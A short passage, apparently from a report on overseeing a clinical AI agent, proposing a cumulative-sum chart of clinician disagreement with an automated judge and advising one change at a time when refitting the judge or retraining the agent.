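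An alarm can replace the fixed schedule. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a cumulative-sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases. The chart keeps a running total of departures from the expected rate, so random errors mostly cancel, while a small but persistent error eventually pushes the total past a limit. Ansari and colleagues note that an earlier chart of this kind for clinical models became less effective in simulations as doctors trusted the model more. The team would do better to base its chart on the comparison group, where nobody acts on the predictions.

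Whatever the interval, the team should avoid refitting the judge and retraining the agent in the same week. If it makes one change at a time and waits for the outcomes, a new residual has fewer possible causes.
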